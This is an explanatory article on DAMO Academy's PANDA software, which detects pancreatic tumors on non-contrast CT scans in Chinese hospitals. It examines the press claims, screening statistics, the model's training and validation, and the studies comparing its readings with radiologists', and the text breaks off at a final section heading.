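# AI that finds tumors doctors missed in Chinese hospitals

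## The January 2026 report and the terms needed to judge it

In mid-January 2026 Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that artificial intelligence had found tumors that doctors might have missed on routine hospital scans. The article, *AI in China spots cancers doctors might have missed* (2026), describes patients at two hospitals in Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai. The software, DAMO PANDA, looks for tumors of the pancreas, the gland behind the stomach that makes digestive juice and insulin. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, built it.

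Xinhua's account opens with a man from Jiaxing, surnamed Fang, who went to a local hospital in early 2025 with a persistent cough. His chest scan looked normal and he went home. Days later the hospital called to say that software had checked the same images and marked a suspicious shadow on his pancreas, which nobody had set out to examine. Fang thought the call was a scam and nearly hung up. Further tests confirmed a tumor, which surgeons removed through small incisions in April 2025. His surgeon, Shen Yiyu, credits the software with saving his life. A fuller version had appeared the previous summer in *嘉兴二院引入阿里达摩院AI筛查 半年确诊27例胰腺癌* (2025) on 央广网, the website of China's national radio. In that version, Fang (a pseudonym) was 54, had only a slight cough, and went in because he lived near the hospital. His wife persuaded him to go back.

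The numbers in Xinhua's article come from the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University. Since late 2024, PANDA had analyzed more than 180,000 chest and abdominal scans there, and doctors had confirmed more than 20 pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026) reports that the hospital's totals had reached over 240,000 scans and 84 cancers by early August 2026. Zhu Kelei, a pancreatic surgeon and the hospital's vice president, told Xinhua that for some of these patients he could say "with certainty that AI saved them."

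The New York Times reported the Ningbo story before Xinhua did. In *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, published on January 2, Vivian Wang gave much the same totals and interviewed one of the patients, Qiu Sijun, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer. Unlike Xinhua, she also quoted specialists outside the project who had doubts about it. *Chinese Hospital Takes AI Leap, Detects Six Early Cases of Pancreatic Cancer* (Qian, 2025) had already covered the pilot's first results, from 40,000 patients, in March 2025.

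The two January articles differ on why Qiu had a scan at all. In Wang's account he came in for a routine diabetes checkup and had no symptoms of cancer. Xinhua leaves him unnamed and has a 57-year-old retiree coming in with stomach discomfort. Two later Chinese pieces side with Wang: 郜 and 张 (2026), in *改写着『生死簿』*, a feature in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, and Zhao (2026), in *Medical AI collaboration form of lifesaving quality control*, an opinion column in China Daily. Either may simply have followed her, but she had interviewed the man himself, so the diabetes version is probably right. (Even the date is unsettled. 夏 places the diabetic patient's scan in late 2023, about a year before the Ningbo trial began.)

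The discrepancy is small, but it affects how impressive the find was, because stomach discomfort gives a doctor more reason than a diabetes checkup does to look closely at the upper abdomen. Qiu also may not have been typical. According to Wang, the Ningbo patients with the most common kind of pancreatic cancer had all come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea, though they had not at first seen a pancreatic specialist.

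### CT scans, plain and with contrast

In computed tomography (CT), an X-ray source circles the patient while detectors on the opposite side measure how much of the beam gets through. A computer combines these measurements into cross-sectional pictures of the body, called slices. Whatever absorbs more X-rays looks lighter, so bone is white and air is black. Soft organs are harder to read because, for example, a tumor in the pancreas absorbs X-rays about as strongly as the healthy gland around it, and the two tend to blend together.

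Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, get around this by injecting an iodine-based dye into a vein before the scan. Tumor and healthy tissue take up the dye differently, so the tumor stands out. A scan with the dye is called a contrast CT, and one without it is called a plain or non-contrast CT.

Contrast CT is a standard way to diagnose pancreatic cancer, but it is poorly suited to screening people who feel well. 郜 and 张 explain that these people have little reason to accept an injection that can cause nausea and a feeling of heat, and Wang adds that many experts advise against using it widely because of the radiation dose. Plain CTs are more common. Many Chinese people have one as part of a yearly checkup, and at the Ningbo hospital it costs about $25 before insurance. The lowest slices of a chest CT usually include the top of the abdomen, which is how a scan for a cough could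 show Fang's pancreas.

### Why doctors find pancreatic cancer late

The pancreas is about 15 centimeters long and lies deep in the body, between the stomach and the spine. A doctor cannot feel it during an examination, and ultrasound often does not show it clearly. A tumor less than two centimeters across usually causes no pain, jaundice or weight loss. When symptoms appear, they resemble those of more common conditions, such as the upper belly pain of a stomach problem or the back pain of a strained muscle. 郜 and 张 report that by the time of diagnosis, more than 80% of patients have a tumor that has spread or grown into its surroundings, and can no longer be cured by surgery. They put five-year survival in China at 8.5%, the lowest for any cancer.

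The Global Cancer Observatory's *China* (2026), a fact sheet from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, estimates that pancreatic cancer caused 122,597 new cases and 112,030 deaths in the country in 2024. That makes it China's tenth most common cancer and sixth leading cause of cancer death, but only about 9 in every 100,000 people develop it each year. The rate rises steeply with age. *Pancreatic cancer burden in China from 1990 to 2023* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates yearly rates of 1.4 per 100,000 among people aged 15 to 49, about 17 among those aged 50 to 74, and 43 among those 75 and older.

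Hope for early detection rests largely on how survival varies with stage, meaning how far the cancer has spread at diagnosis. The review *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* (Shen, Jamali and Katona, 2025) gives five-year survival as 44% for patients whose tumor is still confined to the pancreas, 16% for those whose tumor has reached nearby tissue and 3% for those whose tumor has reached distant organs. Fewer than one patient in seven is diagnosed while the tumor is still confined. Because these figures compare different groups of patients, they do not prove that finding a given patient's tumor sooner would give that patient the survival odds of the earlier-stage group.

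### Two kinds of tumor

"Pancreatic cancer" covers diseases with very different outlooks. The most common and deadliest is ductal adenocarcinoma, whose cells resemble the lining of the ducts that carry digestive juice. A neuroendocrine tumor grows from hormone-making cells. It is usually less aggressive, and it is much rarer, making up under 5% of pancreatic cancers according to *An Exceptional Dataset For Rare Pancreatic Tumor Segmentation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Doctors use the broader word "lesion" for any abnormal spot, which may be either of these cancers, a harmless cyst or a patch of inflammation.

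*Unraveling the Burden of Pancreatic Cancer in the 21st Century* cites American five-year survival rates of 72% for neuroendocrine tumors and 8% for exocrine tumors, the group that includes ductal adenocarcinoma.

Fang and Qiu, the two patients the January articles presented as examples of AI beating one of the deadliest cancers, both had neuroendocrine tumors. These are a less deadly form of the disease, and both patients' chances were fairly good to begin with. Wang writes that Qiu's cancer was a rarer, less aggressive kind. Xinhua says Fang had the same disease as Steve Jobs but does not mention its better outlook.

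The Ningbo totals are less open to this objection than the anecdotes are. Of the roughly two dozen cancers, 20 were ductal adenocarcinomas, according to Oman Observer's *AI is finding deadly tumours that doctors might miss* (2026), a shortened reprint of Wang's article. One of the hospital's patients would have made a better example than Qiu. In January 2025 a 65-year-old man came in after three days of dizziness; an ultrasound and a plain CT showed his doctors nothing wrong, and PANDA then marked a lesion 1.5 centimeters across. 凤凰网's *AI对付癌症，已经快进到“看脸”了* (2026) reports that it was a ductal adenocarcinoma and that surgeons removed it. (His surname is also Qiu in Latin letters, but he is a different man.)

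### Opportunistic screening

Screening means testing people who have no particular reason to suspect they have a disease. A health service normally picks a group, for example by age, and invites its members for a test. Shen and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on such programs, does not recommend routine pancreatic cancer screening for adults without symptoms. Professional societies do recommend it for some people at high inherited risk.

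Opportunistic screening uses scans that patients have already had instead of inviting people to be screened. Software searches plain CTs, taken because of another complaint or during a checkup, for a disease that nobody was looking for. If it rates a scan as suspicious, it issues an alert, which is a prompt for doctors to review the scan and not a diagnosis. If the doctors also find the scan suspicious, they call the patient back for further tests, typically a contrast CT.

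Zhu told Xinhua that the approach adds no financial or physical burden for patients. That is true of the scan, which they were having anyway, but patients whom the hospital calls back face more tests and some days of fear. The value of the scheme depends a good deal on how many of them turn out to be healthy.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three measures describe how accurate a test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it matters most to a patient who has just been told the test flagged them.

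Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 10 of them have pancreatic cancer. An imaginary program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would sort them roughly like this:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The program finds nine of the ten cancers and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy people. Only 9 of its 109 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Healthy people outnumber those with cancer by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are cancers.

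The share of the people tested who have the disease is its prevalence, and the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 100 of the 10,000 had cancer instead of 10, the same program would produce 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise to 48%. Judging how likely an alert is to be correct therefore requires knowing how common cancer is among the people scanned, as well as the program's sensitivity and specificity.

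An existing blood test measures CA19-9, a substance that pancreatic tumors often release into the blood. In people without symptoms, Shen and colleagues report, the test has a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of 82% to 90%. But its positive predictive value is between 0.5% and 0.9%, which means that more than 99 of every 100 positive results are false alarms.

### The argument as premises

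Xinhua tells its story through patients and leaves its argument implicit. For PANDA to have saved the life of someone like Fang, four things must all be true, and the patient gains nothing if any one of them is false.

1. Doctors would have missed the tumor. An alert makes a difference only if the radiologist's own reading, or a later visit, would not have led to the tumor in time. Xinhua writes that "many" of the Ningbo cancers had set off no alert before the software examined the scans. Wang's word, for the patients with ductal adenocarcinoma, is "several."

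2. The alerts are worth acting on. Enough of them must be right to justify the tests and the worry that the wrong ones cause; at Ningbo, by Wang's count, it took about 1,400 alerts to reach some two dozen cancers.

3. Patients return when the hospital calls. Fang very nearly did not.

4. Earlier treatment changes the outcome. When Zhu says that AI saved his patients, he is comparing what happened to them with what would have happened without the alert, and nobody observed the second of these.

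Xinhua also describes the software as part of a "quiet revolution" in early detection that is spreading to remote clinics, a larger claim that depends on one more premise.

5. The same holds for other cancers and in poorer clinics. Xinhua's headline refers to cancers in general, but every tumor in the article is pancreatic. DAMO Academy does intend to go further: 凤凰网 describes its plan to check a single plain CT for cancers of the liver, esophagus, stomach and bowel as well. As for poorer clinics, Xinhua names county facilities in Zhejiang, Yunnan, Hunan and Shanxi that have the software, and gives no results from any of them.

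## How the software finds a tumor on a scan made without dye

PANDA is a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match a set of worked examples. For tumor detection, each example is usually a scan on which a radiologist has outlined the tumor. Such examples are hard to produce from plain CT because radiologists cannot outline early tumors they cannot see. Many doctors doubted that software could reliably find what the human eye could not. If plain CT showed these tumors, they asked, why would hospitals bother with contrast CT? Zhang Ling, who leads DAMO Academy's work on cancer screening, faced this objection for years, according to 陈 (2026) in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*, a LatePost article carried by the Chinese news site Sina.

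Zhang had started with a model for contrast CT. Many patients have both kinds of scan on file, so he tried the model on their plain scans too. To his surprise, it was only slightly worse at recognizing pancreatic tumors. The plain images had to contain some trace of the tumor, whether or not anyone could see it. The project still had little support, and Zhang remembers only three people, including himself and a doctor, who kept working on it early on. It took two or three years to make the model accurate enough for screening.

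### Copying the outline from the contrast scan

Patients with both scans also made it possible to supply the missing outlines. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PANDA, describes how an experienced radiologist outlined each lesion on the contrast CT, where it stood out. Software then used a technique called image registration to copy the outline onto the same patient's plain CT.

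Two scans of one person never line up exactly, because the patient breathes and shifts on the table. A registration program looks for a set of small displacements, one for every point in the picture, that brings one scan as close as possible to the other. It also has to keep neighboring points together, since otherwise it could get a perfect match by scrambling the picture. In general form, the program looks for the deformation φ that makes this sum as small as possible:

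mismatch(plain scan, contrast scan shifted by φ) + λ × roughness(φ)

The number λ sets how much a smooth deformation matters compared with a close match. Applying φ to the radiologist's outline moves it to the corresponding place on the plain scan. According to a trial record on the website Syfrah, the algorithm is VoxelMorph, a neural network that estimates all the displacements in one pass instead of running a new search for each patient.

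The pancreas suits this approach because it is solid and stays mostly in place, whereas the stomach and bowel are hollow and keep moving. A copied outline may still be a few millimeters off, and an error of that size matters most for the smallest tumors. DAMO Academy has since used the same method for the esophagus, according to 申 in *不插管的食管癌筛查，达摩院从一张肺部CT开始*.

The network also needs the correct diagnosis for each lesion, which aligning the scans doesn't provide. For patients with a lesion, the diagnosis came from a pathologist who examined the surgically removed tissue under a microscope. Patients counted as healthy only if they were still free of pancreatic disease two years later, because a radiologist who reported a normal pancreas could have missed a tumor.

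Outlining one tumor in three dimensions can take up to 30 minutes, according to Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Report Supervision*. At that rate, the 2,270 lesions in PANDA's training set would have taken more than 1,100 hours. The method Bassi and colleagues developed makes up for a shortage of outlines by using the reports that radiologists already write. A language model extracts the number, size and location of the tumors from each report, and training penalizes the network when its outlines do not match those details. By combining outlines from contrast CTs with reports on plain CTs, they also trained a network to detect pancreatic tumors on plain CT without copying outlines from one scan to another.

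### The 3,208 training patients

All the training scans came from patients treated between January 2015 and October 2020 at the Shanghai Institution of Pancreatic Diseases, a specialist center attached to a large teaching hospital.

| Diagnosis | What it is | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ductal adenocarcinoma | The most common and deadliest pancreatic cancer | 1,431 |
| Intraductal papillary mucinous neoplasm | A mucus-making growth in the ducts that can become cancer | 254 |
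| Neuroendocrine tumor | A rarer, usually less aggressive tumor | 140 |
| Serous cystic neoplasm | A fluid-filled growth, almost always harmless | 134 |
| Chronic pancreatitis | Long-lasting inflammation | 110 |
| Solid pseudopapillary tumor | A rare tumor that seldom spreads | 98 |
| Mucinous cystic neoplasm | A mucus-filled cyst that can become cancer | 37 |
| Other lesions | | 66 |
| No lesion | | 938 |

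Nearly 45% of these 3,208 patients had ductal adenocarcinoma. A random sample of hospital patients that size would have contained very few cases to learn from, so the researchers took every patient whose lesion the hospital had removed and confirmed, apart from some they set aside for a later test on chest scans. But surgeons operate on tumors that doctors have already found, so the training set lacks tumors that were never noticed, which are the ones opportunistic screening is meant to catch.

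A network can also learn to rely on differences between scans that have nothing to do with cancer. For example, if the cancer patients' scans had thicker slices than the healthy patients' scans, the network could score well by measuring slice thickness instead of examining the pancreas. Cao and colleagues say they guarded against this by keeping scan conditions similar in both groups, including the radiation dose and the water patients drank before the scan.

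They also retrained the network on 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. More data improved performance on every task, most of all on the hardest ones.

### From scan to alert in three stages

**Locating the pancreas.** PANDA first finds the pancreas so that its later stages can process only that region. An abdominal CT consists of tens of millions of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and a small tumor takes up a few thousand of them at most. To find the pancreas, PANDA uses nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that labels each voxel with the structure it belongs to. A U-Net shrinks the image step by step to capture the overall layout, then enlarges it again to label the individual voxels. nnU-Net is a version that configures itself to suit the data. At this stage it works on a lower-resolution copy of the scan, which is faster and precise enough for finding an organ.

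A second nnU-Net examines the pancreas at full resolution and outlines anything that looks like a lesion. A few marked voxels could be a small tumor or a mistake, so Cao and colleagues added a classification head, a small extra network that calculates the probability that the patient has a lesion. It takes features (numerical descriptions of texture and shape) from five levels of the U-Net and uses only the strongest response for each feature anywhere in the image.

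The outlining and the classification train together, and the network tries to reduce a combined error:

total error = segmentation error + 0.3 × classification error

The segmentation error gives equal weight to two measures, Dice loss and cross-entropy. Dice loss falls as the network's outline overlaps more with the true one. Cross-entropy is largest when the network assigns a high probability to the wrong label for a voxel.

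To turn the probability into a yes or no, the researchers chose a cutoff that gave no alert for 99% of the healthy training patients. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alerts but misses more tumors. To test the network on patients it had not been trained on, they trained it on four-fifths of the set, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing.

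The classification head clearly improved detection. With specificity fixed at 99%, an ordinary nnU-Net that judged each patient by the volume of the outlined lesion found 90.3% of lesions, while PANDA's version found 95.2%. Across the training set, the difference amounts to about 110 more patients detected.

**Naming the lesion.** If the detection stage finds something, a third network estimates whether it is one of the seven diseases named in the table above or "other." The network works on a box of 160 by 256 by 40 voxels cut out around the pancreas. It combines another U-Net with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer has a memory of 200 lists of 320 numbers each. During training, these lists become prototypes, which are typical patterns of texture and position that help distinguish lesion types. For a new scan, the network compares the prototypes with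 the features of the image and gives the most weight to the closest matches, an operation called attention.

The doctor then receives an outline of the suspected lesion and a probability for each type.

### Accuracy at the home hospital and elsewhere

Cao and colleagues first tested PANDA on 291 patients from the Shanghai center who were not in the training set. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on 5,337 patients from nine other centers: seven in mainland China, one in Taiwan and one in Prague. A third test used chest scans.

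| | Shanghai center | Nine outside centers | Chest CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 291 | 5,337 | 492 |
| With ductal adenocarcinoma | 108 | 2,737 | 63 |
| With another lesion | 67 | 932 | 51 |
| With no lesion | 116 | 1,668 | 378 |
| Sensitivity for any lesion | 94.9% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Specificity for any lesion | 100% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Ductal adenocarcinomas flagged as a lesion | 97.2% | 96.5% | 92.1% |

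Medical software often does worse away from the hospital where its developers trained it, so the small drop between the first two columns is encouraging. PANDA also did well on tumors under two centimeters, which matter most for early detection. In Shanghai it flagged 12 of 14 ductal adenocarcinomas of that size, but 14 is too few to conclude much from. At the outside centers it flagged 92.2% of 283, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 89% to 95%.

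The test conditions were favorable, however. The outside centers excluded scans spoiled by metal implants or patient movement. Their cancer patients had also already been diagnosed or were about to be, so doctors had found even the tumors under two centimeters. The tests show that PANDA can recognize small tumors on plain CT, but not that it would have recognized the same tumors a year earlier.

PANDA is much less reliable at saying what a lesion is. At the outside centers it named the correct type for 81.4% of the 3,669 patients with a lesion. That sounds respectable until one notices that three-quarters of them had ductal adenocarcinoma, so a program that gave everyone that diagnosis would have scored about 75%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by working out the share of correct answers for each type separately and then averaging across types, so that a rare tumor counts as much as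 a common one. The imaginary program would score 12.5% on this measure. PANDA scored 52.6%, and 60.7% in a similar test on 786 patients in Shanghai. (By ordinary accuracy, the Shanghai result was about as good as that of radiologists' reports based on contrast CT, so part of the difficulty lies in the task.)

In some of these errors, the software mistakes a less dangerous lesion for ductal adenocarcinoma, a deadly cancer. At the outside centers, specificity was 98.8% for detecting any lesion but 95.7% for identifying ductal adenocarcinoma. The second figure implies that the software wrongly labeled about 110 people as having the cancer. It flagged only about 20 healthy people for any reason, so roughly 90 of the 110 must have had some other lesion, or about one in ten of all the patients with other lesions.

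### Tumors outside the picture

A chest CT often stops partway through the pancreas. To prepare PANDA for this, Cao and colleagues randomly cut off part of the pancreas in some of the abdominal training scans. They used no chest scans until the test.

In that test, some or all of the lesion was outside the image in 67% of the patients with ductal adenocarcinoma. PANDA still flagged 92.1% of the 63 cancers, and 75% of those where the tumor was entirely outside the image. It could detect these because a tumor often leaves signs elsewhere in the organ. For example, when a tumor blocks the pancreatic duct, digestive juice builds up behind the blockage and widens the duct.

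Chen describes a 75-year-old woman in Shanghai whose doctors ordered a CT to check her lungs. The scan covered only part of the pancreas and did not show the tumor, but PANDA detected a widened duct and estimated a 75% chance of a pancreatic lesion. A contrast CT then revealed a 1.8-centimeter mass. After surgery, the pathologist found that the invasive cancer measured only one millimeter.

Her case is more impressive than the test itself. Most of the 114 patients with lesions in the chest test were scanned as a precaution when they came to the hospital during the Covid-19 pandemic. The scan typically came only four days before the contrast CT that diagnosed them, and at most 191 days before. Many of these tumors were probably already large enough to cause symptoms, and a larger tumor is more likely to block the duct.

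### Retraining on its own errors

To test PANDA on ordinary patients, the researchers ran it on the scans of 16,420 people who had a plain CT at the Shanghai center in December 2021. They then trained the network further on the false alerts and missed lesions from this group and from the earlier tests. Machine-learning researchers call collecting such cases "hard example mining" and continuing to train an existing model "incremental learning." Cao Kai, a radiologist and the article's first author, described the process to 郜 and 张 as an "error notebook," like the one in which Chinese schoolchildren copy out wrong answers to study them again.

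The researchers also added acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas. They had excluded it from PANDA's original training set, but emergency doctors see it regularly.

The resulting model, PANDA Plus, was tested on the next group, 4,110 people scanned in the first ten days of February 2022. It produced over 80% fewer false alerts than PANDA with no loss of sensitivity, which brought specificity to about 99.9% by the researchers' adjusted count. It also flagged 36 of the 40 cases of acute pancreatitis.

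PANDA Plus is a large improvement over PANDA, but the evidence for it is narrower. The researchers trained it using errors from the nine outside centers, so those centers could no longer provide an independent test. The multicenter results therefore apply only to PANDA, and the 2023 article's evidence for PANDA Plus comes from ten days of scans at the hospital that supplied the training data.

A newer version, PANDA Pro, is in trials. TrialX's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model "PANDAPro"* describes a study at the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University that will compare PANDA Pro with PANDA on past patients, then follow PANDA Pro's use on new plain CTs until August 2027. The hospital was one of the nine outside centers in 2023, so its scans will not be entirely new to the software either.

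### Known weaknesses

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that PANDA is relatively inaccurate with neuroendocrine tumors. These are rare and vary widely in appearance, and some barely differ from the surrounding tissue on plain CT. The training set had 140 of them, one for every ten ductal adenocarcinomas. PANDA missed one of the six among the December 2021 patients. Fang and Qiu, the two patients in the January articles, had this kind of tumor. Their cases show that the software can find such tumors, but are little evidence of how many it misses.

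Pancreatitis is difficult for a different reason. Cao and colleagues mapped which parts of the image the third network relied on and found that it used a widened duct and a shrunken pancreas to identify ductal adenocarcinoma. Chronic pancreatitis also causes both. The network can use other clues, such as the calcium deposits common in chronic pancreatitis, but an alert based mainly on a widened duct could mean either disease.

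Cancer can also spread to the pancreas from another organ, such as the lung. PANDA can detect these tumors, and it flagged one that doctors had overlooked among the December 2021 patients. But none of its eight types indicates that a tumor began elsewhere. Doctors have to work out the origin by other means, because the treatment may be completely different.

Cao Kai told Gao and Zhang that checkup centers generally use a low radiation dose, which makes scans grainy and lesions harder for the model to recognize. The outside test included results from Prague, but the researchers note that they had little data from beyond East Asia.

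### Why software might see more than a radiologist

Cao and colleagues offer two explanations for why PANDA beats radiologists on plain CT, as it did in a direct comparison.

The first explanation is that PANDA was trained on thousands of plain scans with the lesion's position marked and its type confirmed by pathology. Radiologists learn to find pancreatic tumors on contrast CT, and nobody systematically teaches them to do it without the dye. The second is that people are better at telling colors apart than shades of gray, while a network works directly with the numbers that make up the image and can use differences too faint to see.

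Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. Their three experiments on the system's design compared the lesion detector with an ordinary nnU-Net, compared the transformer with a simpler network, and varied the amount of training data. These experiments show which parts of PANDA make it better than other software, but they cannot show why it is better than a person. The article's only citation for the eyesight explanation is a paper on colored microscope slides.

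Other software has a similar advantage. AuntMinnie's *AI models match physicians in pancreatic cancer detection on CT* describes a separate study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who used data from 2,251 patients to build one model for plain CT and another for contrast CT. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Enhance Non-Contrast and Contrast-Enhanced CT Detection of Pancreatic Cancer?* that, for cancers of two centimeters or less on plain CT, the model's sensitivity was nearly 45% higher than that of radiologists working without it. This result makes PANDA's results less likely to be a quirk of one hospital's data, but it fits either explanation.

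Researchers could train radiologists on the same material as the software: a few thousand plain CTs with the copied tumor outlines and the pathology results. If the radiologists then matched the software, lack of training would have been the main reason they missed tumors. If they still could not see the tumors, the limits of human eyesight would be a more likely explanation.

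## What it means that doctors missed a tumor

Doctors can miss a tumor because it is visible in a part of the image that nobody checked, because it is too faint for any radiologist to notice, or because it is outside the image. A program that checks the places doctors skip can save lives without being any better than a radiologist at reading images. PANDA's developers make the stronger claim that it finds tumors radiologists can't see, which requires different evidence.

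### Four kinds of miss

A radiologist usually reads a scan to answer a particular question, and may pay little attention to the rest of the image. After a car hit his electric bike, a 48-year-old Shanghai engineer surnamed Liang had a CT to check for broken bones. He had none and went home. The edge of his chest scan happened to include a short stretch of colon, where DAMO Academy's bowel cancer software marked something suspicious. The hospital called him back, and he turned out to have stage II colon cancer, which surgeons removed. The story comes from 财经网's *阿里肠癌AI上海新华医院试点，及时“扫到”41名无症状患者* (2026), a piece of company publicity that describes the sign on the scan as faint. A radiologist examining the colon might therefore have overlooked it too, but nobody had a reason to examine it. Fang's pancreas, on a chest scan for a cough, was in much the same position. (Doctors also overlook things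 in organs they are examining. 夏 reports that another DAMO program caught 15 liver metastases that doctors had passed over.)

Some tumors are noticeable only to someone who already knows the patient's eventual diagnosis. In 2018 Cao Kai, later the first author of the article that introduced PANDA, was a surgical intern when his supervisor was diagnosed with late-stage pancreatic cancer. After his supervisor died, Cao, who became a radiologist, went through his old checkup records and found a plain CT taken ten months before the diagnosis to look for lung nodules. According to 郜 and 张, the scan showed slight abnormalities in the pancreas. Cao ran PANDA on it and cried when it issued an alert.

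However, Cao knew what to look for. Slight irregularities are common and most mean nothing, so his second reading is weak evidence that the first radiologist made a mistake. PANDA's alert is better evidence, because the software had no information about the diagnosis and rarely flags a healthy pancreas. But this is a single scan, which Cao picked because he knew the patient had cancer.

Other researchers have studied scans from before diagnosis more systematically. *Routine CT scans show steeper fat loss years before pancreatic cancer diagnosis* (Soundappan, 2026) describes an AI model that was two to three times as sensitive as expert radiologists at detecting the cancer years ahead. Mayo Clinic announced in April 2026 that AI can help specialists detect the disease up to three years before diagnosis.

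A tumor may also be invisible on plain CT even to someone looking for it. When the Ningbo hospital called Qiu back, he objected that the report on his scan hadn't mentioned anything. According to 郜 and 张, the doctor answered that the eye could not see the tumor but the AI had. The tumor was less than two centimeters across. The 65-year-old man with dizziness, whose doctors found nothing on his ultrasound or plain CT, may be another such case. A hospital could tell an invisible tumor from one that nobody looked for only by mixing the plain scan with scans of healthy people and asking several radiologists to examine the pancreas in each. Neither man's story includes such a test.

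Finally, the tumor may lie outside the image. The 75-year-old woman in Shanghai had a lung scan that stopped short of her tumor, so no radiologist could have seen it. But the scan did show the widened duct that led PANDA to issue an alert. Her doctors had overlooked this clue, which radiologists know to associate with pancreatic cancer.

These categories overlap. The scan of Cao's teacher was a lung scan, so it is also an example of an organ nobody was examining.

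### 33 radiologists with plain CT

Cao and colleagues tested how much radiologists can see on plain CT when they do examine the pancreas. They recruited 33 readers from 12 institutions: 11 pancreas specialists, 11 general radiologists and 11 residents (doctors still in specialist training). On average, the readers had practiced for 8.3 years and read 510 pancreatic CTs in the previous year.

Each radiologist read the plain scans of 291 Shanghai patients that the researchers had also used to test PANDA. The radiologists knew each patient's age and sex, had no time limit, and sorted the patients into three groups: ductal adenocarcinoma, another lesion, or normal. At least a month later they read the same scans again, this time with PANDA's outline of any suspected lesion and its probability for each group.

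In a second study, 15 pancreas specialists from the Shanghai center read the same patients' contrast CTs alongside the plain ones. These specialists were more experienced than the first group, having read an average of 907 pancreatic CTs in the previous year. The readers' averages below are calculated from PANDA's scores and the differences Cao and colleagues report.

| | Sensitivity, any lesion | Specificity, any lesion | Sensitivity, ductal adenocarcinoma | Specificity, ductal adenocarcinoma |
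|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 readers, plain CT | 80.2% | 93.2% | 58.5% | 91.0% |
| Same readers with PANDA's help | 88.7% | 98.5% | 79.0% | 94.1% |
| 15 specialists, contrast CT | 92.0% | 97.9% | 79.6% | 96.8% |
| PANDA alone, plain CT | 94.9% | 100% | 92.6% | 97.3% |

The best-known result is that PANDA beat radiologists by 34.1 percentage points in sensitivity for correctly identifying ductal adenocarcinoma (third column). The gap was 14.7 points for detecting any lesion. A radiologist who reports a lesion but mistakes it for something less dangerous has made a serious error, but the patient would normally still have further tests.

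Press accounts tend to blur this distinction. *DAMO Academy's AI Breakthrough Makes Pancreatic Cancer Easier to Detect*, on Alibaba's news site Alizila, applies the 34.1% figure to "picking up abnormalities." 凤凰网 describes the figure as a lead over experienced radiologists, although a third of the readers were residents. Some residents did very badly, recognizing as few as 18 of the 108 ductal adenocarcinomas.

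PANDA was better at detecting lesions than all 33 readers, including the 11 pancreas specialists. Every reader fell below PANDA's receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the program's sensitivity and specificity at every possible cutoff. This means that at any reader's own rate of false alarms, PANDA could have found more of the lesions.

The readers did considerably better with PANDA's help, but still worse than the software alone. The average reader correctly named about 15 fewer of the 108 cancers than PANDA, so readers must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that general radiologists may doubt PANDA's results. Part of the improvement could have come from seeing the scans a second time, since no comparison group reread them without help.

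### 15 specialists with contrast CT

The second study's result was more surprising, because specialists reading CT scans with contrast dye did no better than PANDA did on plain CT. PANDA's lead in sensitivity for detecting lesions was small, at 2.9 points, and the researchers claim only that PANDA was no worse than the specialists. Its lead in identifying ductal adenocarcinoma was 13 points. With PANDA's help, the 33 readers in the first study identified about as many of these cancers on plain CT as the specialists did on contrast CT.

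However, the specialists weren't told why the patient had come in, which they would normally know, or given the results of blood tests and earlier scans, which they would often have. In the 786-patient test, the radiologists had all that information, and PANDA only matched their reports. The two tests asked for different things (the 786-patient test had eight possible answers), but the comparison suggests that some of the 13-point lead came from what the specialists weren't told.

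### A test in which 37% of patients have cancer

Of the 291 patients in both reader studies, 108 (37%) had ductal adenocarcinoma and another 23% had a different lesion. Among ordinary patients at the same hospital, about 0.37% had ductal adenocarcinoma. At that rate, each radiologist would have had to read about 29,000 scans to see 108 such cancers.

Adding cancer patients is therefore the only practical way to run such a study, and it lets researchers compare people and software fairly on the same images. Changing the proportion of cancer patients does not by itself change sensitivity or specificity.

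Test conditions can change how radiologists read scans. The radiologists in this test knew that the set contained more patients with lesions than usual, though not how many. They had one organ to examine and as much time as they liked. A radiologist reading a chest scan for a cough has to report on the lungs, has other patients waiting, and almost never finds a pancreatic tumor. In routine work, sensitivity is probably well below the 80% in the test. Specificity is probably higher than 93%, since few hospitals would tolerate a radiologist who wrongly reported a pancreatic lesion in 7% of healthy people.

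The reader studies measure what radiologists can see, but they provide little evidence of how often radiologists overlook a tumor because they are focused on another organ. The studies also include no tumors that doctors had missed, since the patients' own doctors had found every lesion in the set.

The final choice of patients may also have slightly improved PANDA's results. Cao and colleagues removed one healthy patient from the set because of a severely widened pancreatic duct, a sign that PANDA associates with cancer. A single false alert would have lowered its specificity from 100% to about 99%.

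### The check against real diagnoses

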